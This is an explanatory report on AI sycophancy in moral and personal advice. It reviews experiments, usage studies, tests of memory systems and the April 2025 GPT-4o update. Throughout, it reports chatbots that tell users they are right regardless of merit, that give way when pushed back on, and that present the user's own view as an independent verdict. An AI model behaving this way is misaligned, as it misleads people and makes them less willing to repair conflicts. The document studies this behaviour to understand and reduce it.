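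The table gives the estimated difference between people who received approval and people who received disapproval. Trust ratings ran from 0 to 7 and all other ratings from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, named source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
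| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to ask it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In relative terms, belief in being right was 62%, 43% and 25% higher with approval, and willingness to repair the conflict was 28%, 21% and 10% lower. Repair means apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

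The live chat is the best guide to the woman's case, and its effects on conviction and repair are at most half the size of those in the first experiment, presumably because people hold firmer opinions about their own quarrels than about a stranger's. All these outcomes are answers that participants gave right after a single session. Nobody checked whether they later apologised to anyone, or whether the extra conviction lasted until the next day.

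### A gap between two fixed verdicts

These figures compare people who received agreement with people who received disapproval. The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or none at all, so some or all of the gap could come from disapproval making people less sure, rather than agreement making them more sure. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval.

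The live chat still gives unusually clean evidence of how people treat an AI's verdict, because the researchers fixed each chatbot's verdict before the conversation began. Neither verdict depended on who was right, so both had a likelihood ratio of 1. People who knew this would have ignored the verdict, and the two groups would have ended up equally convinced, apart from any effect of the arguments. Instead, they ended up a full point apart on a seven-point scale. At least one group must have been misled about something, but the experiment can't show which.

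The arguments could explain part of the gap. In the live chats, the approving chatbot mentioned how the other person might see the conflict in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the disapproving one did this much more often. Learning why a friend felt hurt is a good reason to reconsider. The woman would likewise have good reason to reconsider if she heard about her brother's possible 10,000 dollars.

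The live chat also can't show that participants were wrong to become more convinced. The researchers deliberately asked for conflicts in which either side could reasonably be defended, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and for them the disapproving chatbot gave worse advice than the agreeing one. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that sycophancy makes users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". The ratings support part of this, since people became surer about one conflict and less inclined to apologise for it. The experiments didn't measure whether people became less willing to reconsider their views in general, as dogmatism would imply.

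### Whether people can tell

Stanford also states that participants reported both kinds of AI to be objective "at the same rate", and concludes that they couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. That would strongly support the claim that people mistake their own opinion, repeated by an AI, for an independent one, but the evidence seems thinner than the wording suggests. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o read participants' written impressions of the AI and count how many described it as objective, unbiased or neutral. The share was 7% with the approving AI and 8% with the disapproving one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.18).

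More than nine in ten participants did not mention objectivity. They may have thought the AI was biased, thought it was fair, or not considered the question. Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited for this reason. It does show that some participants used terms like "free from bias" to describe a chatbot they had just talked to, which had been instructed to take their side.

In the second experiment, participants rated how objective the adviser was. The more objective they thought it was, the larger the gap between approval and disapproval in both conviction (interaction 0.72) and repair (interaction −0.52). In their reply to Meng, as quoted by Simanaitis, Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that perceived objectivity makes sycophancy "more pernicious". The result fits the idea that people give a verdict more weight when they believe the adviser reached it impartially.

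This result calls for caution because participants judged the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply, and those who found the reply convincing may have called it objective for that reason. A wider gap could also equally mean that disapproval from an adviser that seemed objective made people doubt themselves more, which is often what good advice should do.

The first experiment tested tone by writing half the replies plainly and giving the other half the same content in the voice of a close friend. The plain reply to the man who announced the pregnancy said that he was not in the wrong and had handled things as cautiously as possible. The warm one opened with "Hey there" and told him not to beat himself up. Tone had no significant influence on conviction or on willingness to repair. The effect of approval on conviction did not clearly depend on warmth either. The estimated change in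 that effect was −0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.51 to 0.38, so a moderate influence remains possible.

A sober reply therefore does not protect the woman, and it may even be harder to recognise as flattery. Stanford researchers suggest that users miss sycophancy partly because models' replies seldom state outright that the user is right and instead use neutral, academic-sounding language. When one user asked about pretending to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the reply described his actions as "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

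The replies differed in tone, but both the plain and the warm ones presented the approval as the adviser's own judgement, and neither suggested that it depended on what the user thought. The experiment therefore shows that approval works without friendliness, but not whether it would still work if people knew it depended on their own view.

In the second experiment, some participants were told that another person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. People who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more, by 0.56 points for competence and 1.09 for integrity. Yet approval changed conviction and willingness to repair about as much in both groups. This is some evidence against the idea that people weigh a verdict by how far they trust its source, since approval should then have had less effect on those who trusted the adviser less.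 Perhaps some of the effect doesn't depend on how people judge the source, because being told they behaved well is pleasant whoever says it.

### Smaller effects with milder comparisons

Two other studies compared agreeable chatbots with ones that weighed both sides, which is a fairer test than comparing them with a chatbot that always condemns the user. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, had 31 people discuss three moral dilemmas with GPT-4o. One was whether to tell a friend before her wedding that her fiancé had been unfaithful. Another was whether to report a friend's confession to a crime for which an innocent person was under suspicion. Each participant chose an option, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, talked to the AI, and then chose and rated again. The AI used a different style for each dilemma:

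- Active sycophancy praised the participant's choice and disparaged the alternative. Confidence rose by 9.0 points.
- Passive sycophancy avoided any judgement and stressed that the decision was the participant's own. Confidence rose by 8.4 points.
- The neutral style set out advantages and disadvantages of both options. Confidence rose by 4.7 points.

Participants changed their choice in only 3 of the 93 conversations (3.2%). Their scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking differed between the three styles, and Ryu and colleagues report that the neutral style promoted such thinking while the sycophantic styles reduced it. Participants answered the questionnaire only after each conversation, so their scores can be compared between styles but not with their starting levels.

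The neutral style raised confidence about half as much as active sycophancy did, so people seem to become more confident in a choice when they explain it to someone, even if the listener raises the other side. The result for passive sycophancy is harder to reconcile with the argument about false confirmation. It raised confidence almost as much as explicit praise, even though a reply such as "whatever you choose is valid" offers no second opinion to overvalue. People may have heard approval in it, as Cheng and colleagues found with their neutral replies, or they may have become surer because nothing challenged them. With 31 people, the study can't separate these explanations, and it could have missed a real difference between the two sycophantic styles.

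Its participants also recognised the neutral style as the most objective of the three, which seems to contradict the idea that people can't tell the difference. They probably could because they all saw all three styles and could compare them, and because the praise was obvious. The woman has only one reply, so she can't make that comparison.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied policy opinions, which are less personal but often have a moral side. Their 200 participants talked with GPT-5.4-mini about stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The model had instructions to judge claims on their merits, to be mildly agreeable or to be strongly agreeable, or had no special instructions. The instructions to judge claims on their merits also told the model to remain respectful and not to contradict people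 for the sake of it.

Participants still liked the version told to judge on the merits less than the version without special instructions. On five-point scales, they gave it 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the uninstructed version. The uninstructed version scored no worse than the two agreeable ones. Similarly, in the rule-discovery experiment, users of the default chatbot did no better than users of the confirming one. Naveed and Fain found that the uninstructed version was already quite sycophantic. On questions about language research, it sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the version told to judge on the merits.

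The effects on people's opinions were much weaker. Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and they changed their rating of a policy in about 37% of discussions. Neither result differed significantly between the four versions. The only sign of a difference was in how often confidence fell, which was in 13.9% of discussions with the version told to judge on the merits (roughly 20 of 150) and 3.6% with the uninstructed one (roughly 5 of 150). The overall difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.056). Confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly agreeable version, which would be unexpected if agreement protects people from doubt.

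A study of 200 people could easily miss a modest effect. Even so, the difference in confidence seems to be smaller when an agreeable chatbot is compared with one that judges each claim on its merits than when it is compared, as in the live chat, with one that always condemns the user. This makes it more plausible that a good part of Cheng and colleagues' one-point gap came from the condemnation.

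Other evidence suggests that sycophancy has worse effects on political opinions. A September 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues examined chats about polarising political topics. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, according to Naveed and Fain's summary in Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports another of the preprint's results in its headline and notes that the work had not yet passed peer review. If both findings hold, agreement may strengthen a view partly by making people think they are better judges, an effect that the likelihood ratio formula does not include.

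### What the reasons add

An AI's skill at writing plausible reasons is the main concern if people respond mainly to those reasons, but if they respond mainly to the verdict, a bare "I think that's fine" could do nearly as much harm as a reasoned answer.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, separated the two. In May 2023, they asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five others. Before answering, each participant read advice either to push the stranger or not to push him. The advice came with or without an argument of several sentences and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral adviser, though ChatGPT had written all of it. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who afterwards correctly identified the advice and its stated source.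 The table shows how many of them judged it right to push the stranger.

| Advice | Named source | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push him | ChatGPT | 70% | 77% |
| Push him | Moral adviser | 75% | 78% |
| Don't push him | ChatGPT | 27% | 23% |
| Don't push him | Moral adviser | 18% | 19% |

The advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, a large effect on a question that philosophers have debated for decades. Adding an argument to the advice made no significant difference in any of the four rows. For ChatGPT, the influence of the advice was 43 points with an argument and 54 without one, a difference that chance could explain. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant to think about and welcome any advice that spares them from doing so.

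Among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had seen an argument for it did find it more plausible, rating it 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.49 for those who had not. So the reasons may help later, when someone has to defend the choice. If the woman's brother finds out about the loan, she could repeat the AI's argument about privacy between mother and daughter, even if it had played no part in convincing her.

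It is uncertain how far this applies to agreement. Krügel and colleagues did not record what participants thought beforehand, so the advice confirmed some people's views and contradicted others'. No participant had a personal stake, and the arguments for and against pushing the stranger are simple enough that many could have thought of them on their own. A reply about a real inheritance may raise points the user has never considered. More importantly for the argument about false confirmation, the version without reasons still looked like an independent judgement, so the experiment did not test what happens when that appearance is removed.

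An experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, suggests that content can matter a lot when people know less about a subject. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* varied whether an AI's search results favoured or opposed the system and whether its messages were neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller but significant effect of its own. Participants who held the machine heuristic, roughly the assumption that machines are more accurate and impartial than people, were more susceptible to the slanted information. This is a second hint that believing an AI is impartial increases its influence.

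### An experiment that would isolate the claim

None of these experiments told people that the AI's agreement depended on their own view. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of mistaking the agreement for independent confirmation from the effects of comforting approval, the reasons given or the absence of criticism. An experiment could isolate the first effect by giving everyone the same agreement and varying only whether the reply includes a statement that the agreement depends on the user's view.

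Participants would read or recall a moral conflict and privately record their view and how confident they are in it. They would then state the view to an AI, which would agree with all of them and give the same reasons. For one group, the AI would present its agreement as its own conclusion, using phrases such as "having thought this through". For another group, it would add, "My answer follows the view you gave me, and I would have agreed with the opposite view too." Everyone would then report their confidence again.

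With the earlier figures, a participant's confidence should rise from 60% to 86% if she believes the AI reached its verdict independently, and stay at 60% if she believes its admission that it was repeating her view. If confidence still rises in the group that receives the admission, the cause must be something else, such as the AI's reasons or the pleasure of hearing agreement. The difference between the two groups' increases would measure how much of the effect comes from counting one opinion twice.

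The wording of the admission matters. If the AI told a user that it would have advised the opposite if she had not given her opinion, it would reveal its neutral verdict, which is evidence against her view. Her confidence might then drop for a good reason unrelated to the source of the agreement. An admission may also make an AI sound unreliable in general. To check for this, a third group could read the same agreement with a general caution, such as a reminder that AI systems make mistakes. If the caution lowered confidence as much as the admission did, people would be reacting to doubt of any kind rather than to the AI's dependence on their opinions.

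Researchers could also ask participants how likely the AI would have been to agree with someone who took the other side. People who answer "just as likely" understand that its agreement means little. If they become more confident anyway, a mistaken belief about the AI isn't the cause, so telling people the truth would not solve the problem. Researchers could then offer everyone the strongest objections to their view and record who chooses to read them, which would test whether agreement makes people stop deliberating as well as making them more confident.

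The existing results support conflicting predictions about whether it would help for an AI to admit that its conclusion came from the user. The effect was stronger on people who saw the adviser as objective, which suggests that an admission would help. But confidence also rose substantially after replies that offered no verdict, and lower trust in AI did not reduce its influence, which suggests that an admission would help only a little. Based on the spread of ratings in Cheng and colleagues' live chat, a study would need roughly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of independent framing if it accounted for a quarter of the one-point gap.

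A registered trial, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, uses part of this design. Participants answer 40 multiple-choice questions and see an AI's answer to 30 of them. The researchers randomly vary whether the AI is correct and whether it agrees with the participant, and they pay participants for accurately estimating how likely the AI is to be right. They also vary how often the AI agrees with people who are wrong, so the results could show whether users learn to discount an AI that agrees too readily. The questions cover English usage, mathematics, and political and social facts, so participants can eventually find out who was right, while the woman will get no such feedback about the loan.

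## What usage records and surveys show about moral advice from AI

The woman with the loan is invented. Whether replies like the one she got matter to society depends partly on how many people ask an AI questions like hers. The available counts mostly cover broader categories, such as personal decisions, relationships or emotional support.

### How many people ask

Two of the counts come from developers' own records. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model sort ChatGPT messages by topic so that no person read them. Anthropic did something similar with Claude for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The other two counts come from surveys of Americans. One is in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Elon University conducted the other with The Washington Post, and Newsday reported it.

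| Source | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | About a million ChatGPT messages, May 2024 to June 2025 | Personal reflections, or advice on relationships and feelings | 1.9% of messages |
| Anthropic | About 639,000 Claude conversations, one per user, March and April 2026 | Asking what to do in one's own life | About 6% of conversations |
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Using chatbots for emotional support | 10% of adults |
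| Elon University poll | US adults | Personal, emotional or social queries | 27% of adults |

The 1.9% includes many messages unrelated to morality. The example messages that Chatterji and colleagues gave their classifier for this topic include "Im feeling worried", news of a promotion and a question about how to celebrate a tenth anniversary. In the example closest to a moral question, someone asks in French what they are doing to make people hate them. The classifier chose only one topic for each message, so if the woman had asked for help with a letter to her brother, it would probably have put her message under personal writing. Its choices agreed only moderately with those of the majority of human labellers (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

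Anthropic used a definition that fits the loan case better. It covers questions about the user's own life, such as "Should I…?", and excludes requests for general opinions, such as whether eating meat is wrong. Anthropic sorted the 37,657 conversations that qualified into nine domains, including ethics. It doesn't state the share for ethics in its text, but the four largest domains are health, career, relationships and personal finance, and the smallest of these, finance, has 11%. Ethics can therefore be the main topic of at most about 11% of the guidance conversations, or roughly 0.7% of all the conversations sampled. Many moral questions will be in other domains, however, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. The loan case could easily have gone under relationships or finance.

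The surveys are further from moral advice because they ask about emotional support or broader uses. Someone who wants comfort after a funeral may not want a moral judgment, and someone who wants a moral judgment may not think of it as support. Age makes a large difference, as the title of Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) indicates. The Elon poll's 27% is higher than Pew's 10%, probably because its category also includes entertainment, romantic chats and company when alone. About a third of adults under 50 in Pew's survey said they used chatbots for fun or entertainment, so the Elon category could reach 27% even if few people asked for advice. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) surveyed 1,000 adults who already used AI for emotional or social purposes, so its percentages describe those users, not Americans in general.

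These differences explain why claims about the subject vary. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their 1.9% figure with a Harvard Business Review article by Marc Zao-Sanders, which ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, and people are more likely to post about using AI to get through a divorce than about using it to shorten an email.

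### From messages to people

A small share of a very large number can still be many people. By July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, according to Chatterji and colleagues. If 1.9% of those messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, that makes:

18 billion × 0.019 = 342 million messages a week

Estimating how many people sent these messages requires guessing how many each person sent. The average user sent about 26 messages a week across all topics. If people who raised personal matters sent ten messages a week about them, the total would come from about 34 million people, or 5% of weekly users. At five messages each, the number would be about 68 million, and at twenty, about 17 million.

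Estimating how many of the 34 million want moral advice requires another guess. If one in ten were asking what was right, about 3.4 million people a week would be getting moral advice from ChatGPT. If one in a hundred were, the figure would be 340,000. These figures leave out moral questions filed under other topics and everyone who uses a different assistant. It seems safe to say that tens of millions of people a week discuss personal matters with ChatGPT. It is plausible that millions of them want a moral judgement, but these records don't establish it.

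### Repeating a user's values

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of what an AI does with the views it receives, which counts of requests don't show. The researchers took 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply required interpretation more than facts. Claude models then listed the values in each conversation. They included values that the AI's replies only implied, such as "personal agency" when a reply suggested that an unhappy employee reshape their own job, but listed users' values only when users stated them outright.

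A model also classified how Claude had responded to the user's values. In 64.3% of these conversations there were values to respond to, and within that group the published figures work out as follows:

- Claude supported the user's values in 66%.
- It acknowledged them neutrally in 15%.
- It reframed them, keeping the user's concern but turning it in another direction, in 10%.
- It resisted them in 8%.

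Claude's strong resistance came mostly when people wanted harmful or unethical content. It reframed people's views unusually often in conversations about mental health and relationships, so it did not simply endorse everything they said about their private lives.

Huang and colleagues use the term "mirroring" for cases where the user and the AI express the same value. Among conversations in which the user had displayed a value, mirroring occurred in 20.1% of supportive ones, 15.3% of those with reframing and 1.2% of those with strong resistance. The researchers leave open whether mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or sycophancy, and their data can't show which it is.

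One reason is that mirroring a user's values is different from agreeing with her verdict. If the woman says she cares most about harmony in her family, the AI might reply that, for the sake of harmony, she should tell her brother now, before he finds out some other way. That reply mirrors her value but contradicts her view. Another reply might agree that she can stay silent, but give her mother's privacy as the reason, which she never mentioned. That reply would not count as mirroring, even if the AI had reached its verdict because of her opinion.

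Some matches will also be coincidences. Clarity appeared as a value in 16.6% of Claude's replies in the sample, so a user who values clarity would have about a one in six chance of a match even if Claude ignored the user's values. Much of the mirroring may also have nothing to do with moral views. Users stated authenticity more often than any other value, and it came up most in requests for marketing copy, fiction and career materials.

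The main obstacle, as with any single conversation, is that no one can tell from a log what Claude would have concluded without the user's opinion. Anthropic could find out by taking conversations that users have agreed to share, removing the user's opinion and running the model again, much as Blandfort and colleagues did with artificial prompts. Only the first reply would be easy to compare, because the user's later messages responded to the original answer.

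Huang and colleagues also found that Claude stated its values more explicitly when it resisted or reframed a user's values than when it supported them. Users whose values Claude supports therefore tend to see less of the basis for its reply, even though they have more need to check it.

### Sycophancy in requests for guidance

The 2026 study of personal guidance measured sycophancy directly by having another Claude model grade each conversation on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The study found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Since relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, out of 0.09).

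In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. The woman's brother, like the partners and friends in those conversations, isn't there to give his side.

The 9% does not estimate how often an AI presents a user's view as its own conclusion, because the grader had no neutral verdict to compare each reply with. The grader could pass a calm reply even though the woman's opinion had changed the verdict, and could fail a reply for excessive praise even though it gave no verdict.

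Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user did not. Users pushed back more often about relationships (21%) than about other topics (15%). Anthropic suggests that pressure and hearing only one side make it harder for Claude to stay neutral. That is plausible, but users may also push back more in the kinds of cases where Claude tends to flatter anyway, and the records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

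When an AI reverses its answer under pressure, the user can at least see the change. If the AI first tells the woman to speak to her brother and then changes its advice when she objects, she has seen an answer that went against her view. Unless her objection contained a new fact or a good argument, the first answer is better evidence than the second. She may not realize this, because winning someone over can feel like having been right.

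Anthropic trained its next models on invented relationship conversations based on these patterns. It reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. The test started from real conversations in which earlier models had given in to the user. Much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic doesn't claim to know how much of the improvement came from this training.

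What people did after these conversations is mostly unknown. In 22% of cases, people mentioned that they had also looked for support elsewhere, such as from family, friends, professionals or websites. The other 78% may have done so without mentioning it. Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead. Users' ratings are a poor measure of Claude's influence. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* covers an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations, which found rare cases where Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. Those people initially rated the conversations positively.

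### Views that the user does not restate

Someone who knows that her opinion can influence an AI might leave it out of her question, but this works only if the AI has no other source for it. In a long conversation, her earlier messages can influence the reply. Many assistants also have a memory system, which saves short notes from past conversations and adds them to the prompt in later ones. Suppose the woman remarked in the spring that money between a parent and child is nobody else's business. In the autumn, she might describe the loan without giving an opinion and believe the verdict is neutral, even though the prompt includes a note of her earlier remark.

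Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with 200 moral dilemmas from a collection called Moral Stories, whose compilers had excluded controversial norms. For each dilemma, a language model invented a norm that could lead someone to endorse the immoral action. Two further copies of a model then acted out a conversation in which a user expressed the norm to an assistant. Afterwards the researchers put the dilemma to the model under test, giving it either nothing else, the whole earlier conversation, or only the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made of it. GPT-5.2 produced these results:

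| Added to the prompt | Correct answers | Correct answers that switched to the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8% | 1.0% |
| The whole conversation | 89.7% | 5.7% |
| Notes by Zep | 78.6% | 18.1% |
| Notes by MemOS | 62.3% | 34.3% |
| Notes by Mem0 | 55.7% | 41.2% |

Models switched far more often when given the notes than when given the conversation the notes came from. Claude Sonnet 4.6's switching rate rose from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes, and Kimi K2.5, an open model, reached 69.8%. Bensal and colleagues attribute much of this to how memory systems compress a conversation. Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes for each moral conversation, and these tended to preserve what the user believed but omit the assistant's objections. When the assistant criticised the user's norm instead of supporting it, the switching rate fell only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0,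 but from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep. When the user accepted the criticism, however, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

Because each dilemma had only two answers, we can calculate how much Mem0's notes weaken GPT-5.2's agreement as evidence that a user is right. With nothing added, GPT-5.2 would agree 94.8% of the time with a user who was right and 5.2% of the time with one who was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 18. With Mem0's notes from a mistaken user, it agreed with that user 44.3% of the time. Even if it always agreed with users who were right, the ratio could be no higher than 1/0.443, or about 2.3. Agreement should raise the confidence of a user who starts at 60% to 96% without the notes, and to at most 77% with them.

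The experiment also offers some evidence that models copy right views more readily than wrong ones. When the simulated user held the correct view, the memory notes turned 72% to 87% of initially wrong moral answers into right ones, a higher rate than that at which wrong views turned right answers into wrong ones. But the comparison rests on few cases, since GPT-5.2 initially got only about ten of the 200 dilemmas wrong. The difference may also reflect difficulty, because a model probably gives up an answer more easily on a dilemma it finds hard.

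The conversations were artificial, although most human raters found them at least partly realistic. The dilemmas also had agreed answers. On a contested question like the loan, a model's verdict may be less stable, and a remembered remark could shift it more. But each test used a stored norm written to favour the wrong answer to that dilemma. Few remarks people make in passing will bear so directly on a question they ask months later.

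A less targeted test found a smaller effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement from an AI, each suited to one of 953 invented people, on moral, factual and other subjects. Adding a profile of that person just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. They also cite Jain and colleagues (2026), who found that agreement rose both with a user's past interactions and with memory profiles.

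Some of the effect seems to come from personal conversation itself. A conversation with a different invented person increased inappropriate agreement, even though it contained nothing about the user's views. Long analytical text slightly reduced it, so the length of the context alone does not explain the effect. An AI that has spent an hour talking with the woman about her mother may be more likely to side with her about the loan, even if she has given no hint of her opinion.

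This makes a neutral verdict harder to get than the definition implies. She would need to turn off memory, start a new conversation and describe the case without giving her opinion, and few people would think to do all three.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can also make a model more agreeable for all users at once, whatever their prompts. The best-documented case is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. By September, when The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* recalled the withdrawal, the episode had become part of a wider concern about people who developed harmful thoughts after long hours with chatbots.

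OpenAI explained the causes in a May 2025 post, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. It had made several changes, including training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened another training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that memory made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

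The checks before release did not stop the update. It did well on automatic tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results, and none of the tests that decided a release specifically measured sycophancy. The same preference for agreement could therefore influence both the training and the user trial meant to catch its mistakes. OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

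The episode shows that a company can unintentionally change how readily a model agrees with millions of people within days. It is weaker evidence about moral verdicts, because OpenAI's account contains no before-and-after figures for them. If the woman had asked about the loan on 20 April and again on 26 April, she might have received different answers because of the update rather than anything in her mother's will. Users noticed the update quickly because its flattery was blatant. They would have been much less likely to notice if it had changed only the verdicts and kept the old tone.

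## Whether agreement at scale produces moral echo chambers and less deliberation

When a company makes a model more agreeable for millions of people at once, the effect on society depends on what happens to the differences between those people. Writers on the subject often run three outcomes together:

- Hardening: users become surer of the views they already held.
- Drift: users all move towards the model's own neutral verdict.
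- Moderation: users on both sides become less sure or less extreme.

Hardening widens the differences between people, while drift and moderation narrow them.

### The three outcomes in a population of 1,000

Suppose 1,000 people consider whether an heir may keep quiet about an old loan. 600 think silence is permissible, 400 think it is wrong, and each is 60% sure of their view. Each then asks an AI, believing that it judges independently and is right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example. The table shows the probability each group would then assign to silence being permissible.

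| What the AI does | The 600 who favour silence | The 400 who oppose it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Copies each user's view | 86% | 14% | 71 points |
| Tells everyone that silence is wrong | 27% | 14% | 13 points |
| Gives each user one sound objection, which lowers their odds of being right from 1.5 to 1.2 | 55% | 45% | 9 points |

When the AI copies each user's view, the two groups end up much further apart, even though nobody changes sides or gets new information. A poll of only which side people are on would show 600 against 400 both before and after, so researchers looking for hardened views have to measure confidence or strength of opinion.

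Drift and moderation are harder to tell apart because both narrow the gap. The difference shows in people who already shared the model's view. The 400 who already thought silence was wrong become surer when the AI tells everyone so, and less sure when it gives everyone an objection.

One AI can also strengthen some users' views and reverse others'. If its neutral verdict is that silence is wrong but it copies the user's view half the time, about 300 of the 600 hear agreement, and their confidence in their view rises to 86%. The other 300 hear disagreement, and their confidence falls to 27%, so they change sides. A poll would now find 700 people against silence, which looks like drift, although half of the original majority has become more confident in its view.

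### What people decide after an ordinary chat

Unlike Cheng and colleagues' study, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group that received no advice. In it, 1,510 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Eight of the 30 were partly moral, such as how much of three dollars to send to a stranger, or how much of a prize to take from a contest's winner and give to the loser. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without advice, while others decided after chatting with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes, usually starting with a message that mentioned their leaning.

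The chatbot was sycophantic in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Even so, the chats brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, their choices were on average about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Chatting narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and the effect did not differ significantly between moral tasks and the others. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that chatting would push the two sides apart.

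Part of the 0.22 narrowing may be an artefact, because three of the tasks offered only two options, and random changes of mind in those tasks would pull the groups together. When the researchers used participants' certainty instead of their choices in those three tasks, the narrowing fell to 0.13.

The result closest to the example of 1,000 people concerns how sure participants were that the best choice lay on the side they had favoured. Based on the example, the gap in confidence should have more than tripled, but in the experiment it hardly changed (it narrowed by 0.05 standard deviations, p = 0.18). Participants did become somewhat surer that their exact choice was the best one for them.

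Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped by raising points that people had missed, and it did improve accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. But the main result pools 30 tasks, so it doesn't show whether people moved towards the middle (moderation) or towards whatever the chatbot favoured in each task (drift). Either would bring the groups together, and Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation fits both equally well.

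The researchers also tested a chatbot with an extra instruction to help users feel confident in their leaning. Its share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the narrowing disappeared. These users ended up no closer together or further apart than people who had no chat, but they were surer of their choices than users of the ordinary chatbot. If the trend between the two versions continued in a straight line, chats would start pushing people apart once about 80% of the considerations were supportive, though two versions are too few for a reliable forecast. The reply that agreed with the woman about the loan gave only reasons for silence, so its share was 100%, well above what the experiment tested.

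She also had more at stake than these participants, who had no past conduct to defend. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where identity or ego is involved. They cite the preprint by Rathje and colleagues on political attitudes, but they summarize it as finding no effect from standard models either.

### Drift towards the model's view

Drift requires a model to have leanings of its own, and on political questions many do. A University of Copenhagen news release, *Researchers* (2026), reports that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain parties when people ask how to vote. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda on chatbots that offer several perspectives, summarises studies in which most larger models lean slightly left on average. The same model may still lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights.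 The agenda also cites a 2026 study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which chatbots often changed people's opinions more than paid professional debaters did. Unlike a chatbot in a debate, which keeps to its side, the woman's AI gave up its neutral verdict as soon as she stated her own.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how a population could converge on a false belief even if the AI starts with no leaning. In its mathematical model, one AI and a number of people estimate the same unknown quantity. In every round, each person takes a noisy measurement and reports their overall belief to the AI, which combines the reports and sends the result back to everyone. People then add this result to their own measurements as though it were new information, although it already contains what they reported earlier. They report their updated beliefs to the AI in the next round.

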